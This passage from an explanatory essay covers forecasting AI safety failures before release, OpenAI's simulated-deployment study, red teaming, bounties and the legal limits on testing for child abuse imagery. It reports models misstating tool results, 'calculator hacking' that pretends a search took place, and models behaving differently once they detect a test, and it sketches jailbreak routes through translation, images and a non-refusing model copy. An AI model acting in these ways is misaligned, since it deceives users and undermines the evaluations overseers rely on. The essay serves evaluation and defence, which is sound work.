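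*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, seems to describe an earlier version of this work. It says the forecasts are typically too high and that this error favours safety. The later paper adds a test on real prompts, with less reassuring results. The researchers took prompts marked as toxic in the moderation records of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word.

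For all eleven open models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the worst size for each model, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. These figures come from test sets of only 44 prompts, and an offensive first word is a poor measure of harm. On a broader sample of WildChat prompts, forecasts for a similar score were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 25,000. Developers therefore can't correct forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

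Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast failures in the deployment set from results on the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and the error itself by a factor of nearly eight.

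A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. When the researchers left out a rule that discourages training from raising the risk, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a leaked password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their first attempts on toxic prompts also left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the method kept those answers normal and reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had eight billion weights, so nobody knows whether the method would work on a leading commercial model.

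Angell and colleagues measure rare harmful answers with a method that lets a judge assess whole answers, so the forecast no longer depends on one fixed sentence. They had Grok 3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, estimated p for every version, and used a random 30% of the versions to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the random split put different wordings of the same request in both groups, and the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first. The experiment shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, which is much easier than predicting the effect of new kinds of request.

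Testers may also become able to measure p with fewer answers from the model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a small open model with a copy that no longer refuses. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request and extrapolate to the original model. The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to identify requests that the model would eventually comply with. They point out that the pattern found by Jones's team may come more from the mix of prompts in a test set than from variation in the model's answers. If so, testers have to refit the line whenever the mix changes.

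### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI forecasts failures by testing unreleased models on real user requests instead of invented ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next answer. An automated audit then looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model counts the known kinds. The forecast for each kind is the share of answers that contain it. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

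OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that it had started using this method before releases.

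For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's standard tests, which consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed answers to 6.7% of the difficult prompts about sexual content, but only 0.11% of its answers in real use contained such material. For harassment, the figures were 21% and 0.06%.

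A hard test can still be useful if its failure rate rises and falls with the rate in real use. In 13 cases, a new model's real failure rate differed from its predecessor's by a factor of at least 1.5, and both the simulation and the difficult prompts could be used to predict the change. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Over all 27 cases, including smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times, a difference that chance could easily explain.

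Predictions based on the difficult prompts were wrong in six of the 13 cases, and three of those six were about extremism. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so the test predicted no change each time, but the actual failure rate rose, then fell, then rose again.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The strictest test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered their predictions and hypotheses before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new predictions before looking at the results. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast the 20 rates more accurately than the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.

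The results did not support this hypothesis. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were correct, so a few bad misses can outweigh many small improvements. In six of nine categories, the simulation beat forecasts based on the difficult prompts, but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they had to correct errors in the data after seeing the outcomes.

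The table shows some of the rates, as incidents per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
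| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rates for violent crime and false claims about tools well, where the old rate would have been a poor predictor. But its forecast was too low in eight of the eleven categories of harmful or sensitive content. For sexual content involving minors, it predicted a rise of about 10%, but the actual rate rose by about 70%.

The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. When they had GPT-5.4 answer real users' past conversations with GPT-5.4, the simulation should have reproduced the real rates but did not. They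 estimate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause, but would need another release to show that the fix works.

The reported correlation between forecast and real rates across three releases is strong, at 0.91. This doesn't show that the forecasts were precise, because some kinds of misbehaviour are 100 times as common as others. A forecast that got only their rough order right would also correlate strongly with the real rates.

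The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that their audit would have detected it before release. Detecting a new problem is arguably more useful to a developer than knowing its exact rate. But this was a single, fairly common problem, so it is little evidence that the audit would find a rare one.

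Tools make a realistic simulation harder, because an answer may depend on a file or web page that has since changed. The researchers couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might do the damage they wanted to predict. Instead, they had another model imitate the tools' responses and tested it on coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. When that model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use, a judge could no longer tell real sessions from simulated ones.

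Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method without OpenAI's data. The researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. When comparing two models, the forecasts were right about which would misbehave more about 64% of the time.

### Models that recognise a test

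A forecast from a test can also fail because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Real conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched its private reasoning for remarks about being tested.

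| Sessions | GPT-5.2 labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| Coding and mathematics tests | 99% or more | 0% |

A model is more likely to change its behaviour if it thinks about being tested unprompted than if it can only identify a test when asked. When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the coding and mathematics tests, often from their exam-like format, but its reasoning never mentioned an alignment test while it was doing them. Its reasoning may leave out things that influence its answers, so the figures in the second column could be too low.

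This comparison did not include sets of harmful requests or any test designed around images. Those tests may well be recognizable too, since few ordinary users upload a white picture with one line of black text asking for something illegal. If a model has learned to refuse all such pictures, its score will overstate how well it handles a harmful request about a holiday photo. The simulation reduces this problem because its requests come from real users.

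### Could either method predict image misuse?

There seems to be no published forecast of image misuse that anyone has checked against real use. *FailSAE* (2026) describes a method for predicting whether an image classifier will mislabel a given picture, but the method doesn't estimate how often people will misuse a product.

Jones and colleagues used only text, though their mathematics would also work with images. A model that reads photos and writes text has an elicitation probability for each pair of photo and question. For an image editor, testers would have to generate many pictures per request and have a judge check them all. With 100 pictures per request, most probabilities far below 1% would be estimated as zero, and a test of 1,000 requests would need 100,000 pictures. The test set would also have to include the right kinds of photo, because the extrapolation can't account for kinds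 that are missing from it.

OpenAI's study probably contains little or no evidence about images. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, and they don't state whether uploaded photos count as attachments. ChatGPT users upload photos in much the same way as documents, so the exclusion probably removed most photos. The study reports no separate results for any that remained.

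The sample may also leave out many people who misuse the product. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats and API use. Someone making fake nudes of a classmate has reason to use a temporary chat or refuse to share data. Because the researchers checked their forecasts against the same group of users, a forecast could look accurate and still miss much of the misuse.

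The simulation also keeps the user's messages fixed and generates only one new answer, so it can't show what a user would do after a refusal. This matters when people reword a request until it works. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but that result is for average use and may not apply to determined attackers.

Failures of a new product feature are even harder to forecast. When X let users edit other people's photos through Grok in December 2025, it had no earlier requests to that feature to replay. Old chatbot conversations would have contained few requests to undress a stranger in a photo, because the chatbot couldn't do it in a public reply. The extrapolation method wouldn't have helped much either, because it is designed for failures too rare to appear in a test, and these edits were not rare.

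Neither simulation nor extrapolation is reliable for a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure, while a billion conversations after release would contain about 100. Williams's team suggests oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate, but this works only if the old conversations contain something similar to the failure. Extrapolating from 1,000 requests to ten million would cover four orders of magnitude, and Jones's team tested extrapolation over at most three.

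A developer could first release a new image feature to a small group and use that group's requests to forecast failures. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic in this way, to estimate how much longer a release can continue at low risk. The developer would have to update the forecast often. Demand for Grok's edits surged after a single post by Musk, so a forecast based on the previous week's requests would have been out of date within a day.

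## How can developers find attacks that their tests missed?

Forecasts made by extrapolation or simulation fail when their data leaves out a whole kind of request. Developers have to look beyond their existing tests to find such requests.

### Why testers miss whole kinds of attack

Every test starts from a list of harms, and Madhava Gaikwad argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that such a list reflects the people who wrote it. The standard safety benchmarks are in English and assume American or British law and Western institutions, while people all over the world use the models, a mismatch called the threat-model coverage gap.

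Several studies have found that automated attackers discover more weaknesses than human red teamers, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts this finding but disagrees with readers who conclude from it that companies will soon not need human testers. The studies count successes within a fixed list of harms, and searching that list more thoroughly doesn't reveal harms that are missing from it.

Cryptographers also missed attacks. For about two decades, academics judged a system by the security of its mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. Later attacks also came from outside the mathematics. For example, researchers learned to recover a secret key by timing a device's computations.

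Gaikwad's medical examples are tests that excluded or underrepresented some groups of people. From 1977 to 1993, US regulators kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, mainly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

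Gaikwad concludes that outsiders have to widen the tests. The examples also support keeping good incident records, since Anderson found the gap by studying fraud that had already happened. But finding a gap is not enough, because researchers had documented the oximeter problem years before 2020 without prompting a fix.

Gaikwad's own experiment used only text. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 when the same requests were translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3% of 375). The significance test overstates the evidence because it treats the 375 translations as independent, though they come from the same 75 requests. Still, eight requests drew unsafe answers in Swahili and none did in English. If the two languages were equally risky, all eight would be in Swahili only about once in 256 times. Software translated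 the requests and judged the answers, so some of the recorded failures may be translation or judging errors. Derner and Batistič found a similar weakness with text in images.

The coverage gap doesn't explain every miss. Sexual images made without consent were a well-known harm long before Grok's photo edits, so developers didn't need an outsider's perspective to think of them.

### Scoring search and coverage separately

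Gaikwad proposes two scores for red teaming. Search efficiency measures how well testers find failures within a stated threat model. Threat-model expansion measures how quickly they find kinds of harm that nobody had listed.

For example, a puzzle app's assistant might be allowed to give crossword hints but not the solution. One team finds 200 typed requests that get the solution. Another finds only five attacks, but one uses a photo of the puzzle, a type of input not included in the test plan. The first team does better on search efficiency and the second on expansion. An ordinary attack count would show only that the first team found 40 times as many attacks.

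The second score will be hard to measure because nobody knows how many unlisted harms remain, and a team could improve its score by splitting one new harm into several. It is easier to meet Gaikwad's other request, that each benchmark list the languages, jurisdictions and settings it covers and those it leaves out.

### Automated search

Most automated tools for attacking models that read images improve strategies that their designers chose. *TreeTeaming* (2026) describes a program that also looks for new strategies, repeatedly choosing between refining a promising one and exploring a different one. On 11 of the models tested, its attacks succeeded more often than those of any earlier method. Its new strategies were more diverse than all the previously public sets combined.

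This is good evidence that automated search can find unfamiliar attacks on image inputs. But those attacks may be new ways to cause harms that are already on the developers' list. A search for ways to obtain weapons advice won't reveal that users want to make fake nude photos of their colleagues. Automated search therefore complements people who know how others might use a product, and is particularly useful once one of them has suggested where to look.

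### Competitions and bounties

In a public competition or bounty, a developer or organiser invites people to attack a model and pays for attacks that work. This can bring in people with a wider range of languages and backgrounds than any company could hire. The 60,000 attacks mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* show how much a crowd can produce, but the figure doesn't show how many separate weaknesses people found or how many attacks used an image.

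A bounty's rules largely determine what participants look for. If it pays only for typed jailbreaks, few people will spend time on images. A bounty that accepts images should let people submit the original file, because compression can change the pixels an attack depends on. Most jailbreak bounties would not have paid for Grok's swimwear edits, because users obtained many of them without defeating a safeguard. An organiser could reward the coverage Gaikwad wants by reserving a prize for harms missing from the official list.

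Researchers who test a product outside such a programme may lose their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven top developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers.

### Staged release and monitoring

A staged release can reveal needs that tests overlook, such as blind users' wish for descriptions of faces during GPT-4V's early access.

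A small group of early users seldom exposes rare failures. If 1,000 users send ten requests each and the product fails once in 100,000 requests, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 10%. Few malicious users will volunteer for early access. The early-access stage also has to last long enough for the developer to act on the results.

Monitoring after release covers many more people than testing before release. OpenAI used it to check its forecasts for GPT-5.4, including forecasts of failures so rare that a test before release would need tens of thousands of realistic requests to measure them. That check probably covered few photos, if any, so it doesn't show that monitoring works as well for images.

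Monitoring misses disguised requests that neither the filters nor the graders detect, and anything people do with an open model on their own computers. Outside reports can fill some of these gaps, but Gaikwad points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. A developer that updates its tests only from those databases will learn mostly about harms its tests already cover.

### Repairing a known fault

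Once a developer knows about an attack, it can add a filter, retrain the model or switch off a feature. Switching off a feature is the least targeted option, but unlike many narrower fixes, it doesn't depend on recognising the next version of the attack. X's narrower block on revealing edits, for example, mostly stopped edits involving bikinis but not those involving leotards.

There is little good evidence on how well repairs last. Gaikwad contrasts the 9.3% failure rate with the 79% that another team measured for GPT-4 in 2023, suggesting that developers had learned from earlier incidents. But the two studies tested different models, so the difference can't measure the effect of any repair. Checking whether OpenAI's response to Mindgard's test worked would require trying related prompts as well as the ones Mindgard reported.

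### Turning an incident into a test

Suppose a user of the puzzle app uploads a photo of a crossword printed on a tea towel, and the assistant solves it. The developer had tested typed clues and photos of newspapers. It could turn this incident into a test in five steps:

1. **Record it.** Keep the photo, the request, the answer, the number of attempts, the model version and the safeguards running at the time. Then replay the request on that version to confirm the failure.
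2. **Find the assumption that broke.** Here, the safeguard seems to have relied on crosswords appearing on paper.
3. **Build a family of variants.** The developer photographs puzzles on ten kinds of surface, including mugs, blackboards, T-shirts and cakes, with 50 photos of each.
4. **Hold some kinds back.** The people repairing the assistant see six kinds of surface. Another team keeps the other four, with 200 photos, and doesn't show them to anyone working on the repair.
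5. **Test the repair on the variants it has never seen.** Before the repair, the assistant solved 120 of the 200 held-back puzzles. Afterwards it solves six.

A fall from 60% to 3% suggests that the assistant has learned something general about crosswords. If it had learned only to refuse tea towels, it would still solve about 120.

The developer has to hold back whole kinds of surface. If it split the photos at random, mugs would appear in both groups, and a repair that only worked on familiar objects would look better than it was. Even with 200 photos, the test covers only four new kinds of surface, so the 3% is a rough guide to results on a fifth kind.

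The test also needs harmless requests, such as a question about how to wash the tea towel, because otherwise an assistant that refused to discuss tea towels at all would pass. After the repair, the developer can add the variants to its regular tests and rerun them whenever it changes the model or a filter. It should also make new variants from time to time, because the held-back photos are no longer an independent check once engineers have used them to improve the repair.

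Developers who did not foresee an attack like the tea towel can learn about it from one user's report, then use automated search to help produce variants.

### When the test itself may be a crime

Developers can't treat every harm this way. Creating sexual images of children is illegal in many places, even with AI, so a red teamer who produces one may have committed a crime. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warns that this applies even if the tester produces the image by accident.

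The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that the law prevented companies from checking whether their safeguards worked, or made checking very risky. Parliament responded with section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets a minister make regulations giving authorised testers a defence against a list of offences. The list also covers extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, allow the minister to withdraw it, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The Internet Watch Foundation expects the scheme to cover AI developers and child protection organisations, including itself.

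Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets the minister create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve first. The government does not appear to have made any by early December. If it hadn't, British testers still lack the new protection. The section also doesn't require anyone to test. When the government announced the plan, some campaigners argued that it had to do more, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

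The scheme could also give testers a lawful positive control, a model known to have the weakness. For child abuse imagery, that could be a model adapted to produce it. Possessing such a model becomes an offence under the same act once the relevant sections take effect, but the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) explains that ministers could permit suitable organisations to possess one for testing.

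Mithani (2025) reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that American testers had no federal protection from prosecution. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing such material, but testers there can still be prosecuted under federal law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, which would guarantee that responsible testers won't be prosecuted. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise.

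One objection to giving testers immunity is that offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would reduce this risk but exclude independent researchers. Immunity also faces political resistance because it could look like a favour to large technology companies.

Congress does not appear to have acted since. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act, which concerns the publication of intimate images without consent. The tracker is selective, so this is weak evidence. Two other proposals would protect related activities, but neither seems to cover a tester who tries to make a model produce an illegal image. The Senate's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* would limit the liability of companies that store child sexual abuse material for the police. The Washington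 Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* describes another bill, which would protect developers that follow guidelines for removing such material from training data.

Developers rely partly on indirect tests when a direct test would be illegal. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children, suggests that a model that can depict both children and nude adults can probably combine the two. Testers can check each ability separately without asking for the illegal combination.

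This test shows what the model may be able to do, but not whether the product's filters would stop it. A model that does poorly on one of the two abilities may also still be able to combine them. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about early experiments in which researchers removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still combine that concept with another, in this case to produce a child wearing glasses.

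A developer could also switch off image generation and test only the filter that reads requests. That should reduce the legal risk, but it misses requests that look harmless but produce illegal images. Tests with real abuse material need an authorised partner. Thorn's engineers told Mithani that waiting for such partners to review results slows their work, and that they would do more red teaming if the law were clearer.

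After the Grok episode, Pfefferkorn called again in the New York Times for a safe harbour. Pfefferkorn, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, argues that the lack of protection deters companies from testing. That may help to explain weak safeguards against images of children, but not the swimwear edits of adults, which testers could have tried on photos of consenting colleagues.

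### Is it enough to fix faults after release?

No test finds every fault, so developers will learn about some from users after release. Delaying GPT-4V until OpenAI had found all its errors would also have kept it from blind people who were benefiting from it, and some of those errors would probably never have come up in a laboratory. For a fault like a misread menu, it is reasonable to release the product and fix the fault later.

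The same argument is much weaker for sexual images of real people. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, point out that creating an image of child abuse does harm even if nobody shares it, whereas they say other synthetic content causes harm only when people share it. British law is stricter, since creating a fake intimate image of an adult can be an offence in itself. A repair can protect later victims, but classmates will still remember a picture they have seen and may keep copies they have saved.

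An attack can harm many people before even a fast repair. At the average rate implied by CCDH's estimate, Grok produced about 270,000 sexualised images a day. Some may have involved no victim, but even a perfect repair within 24 hours would have come too late for a great many people. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

CCDH, a campaign group, complains in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* that AI companies too often release products and respond only after people have been harmed. This is a generalisation, but it fits the Grok episode well. In my view, developers can reasonably fix a fault after release if it was hard to foresee or its effects are easy to reverse. But the use of Grok to undress strangers in photos was foreseeable, and its effects are hard to reverse. X could have launched Grok's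 image tools without letting users edit other people's photos, and added that feature once its filters had passed a test on such requests.
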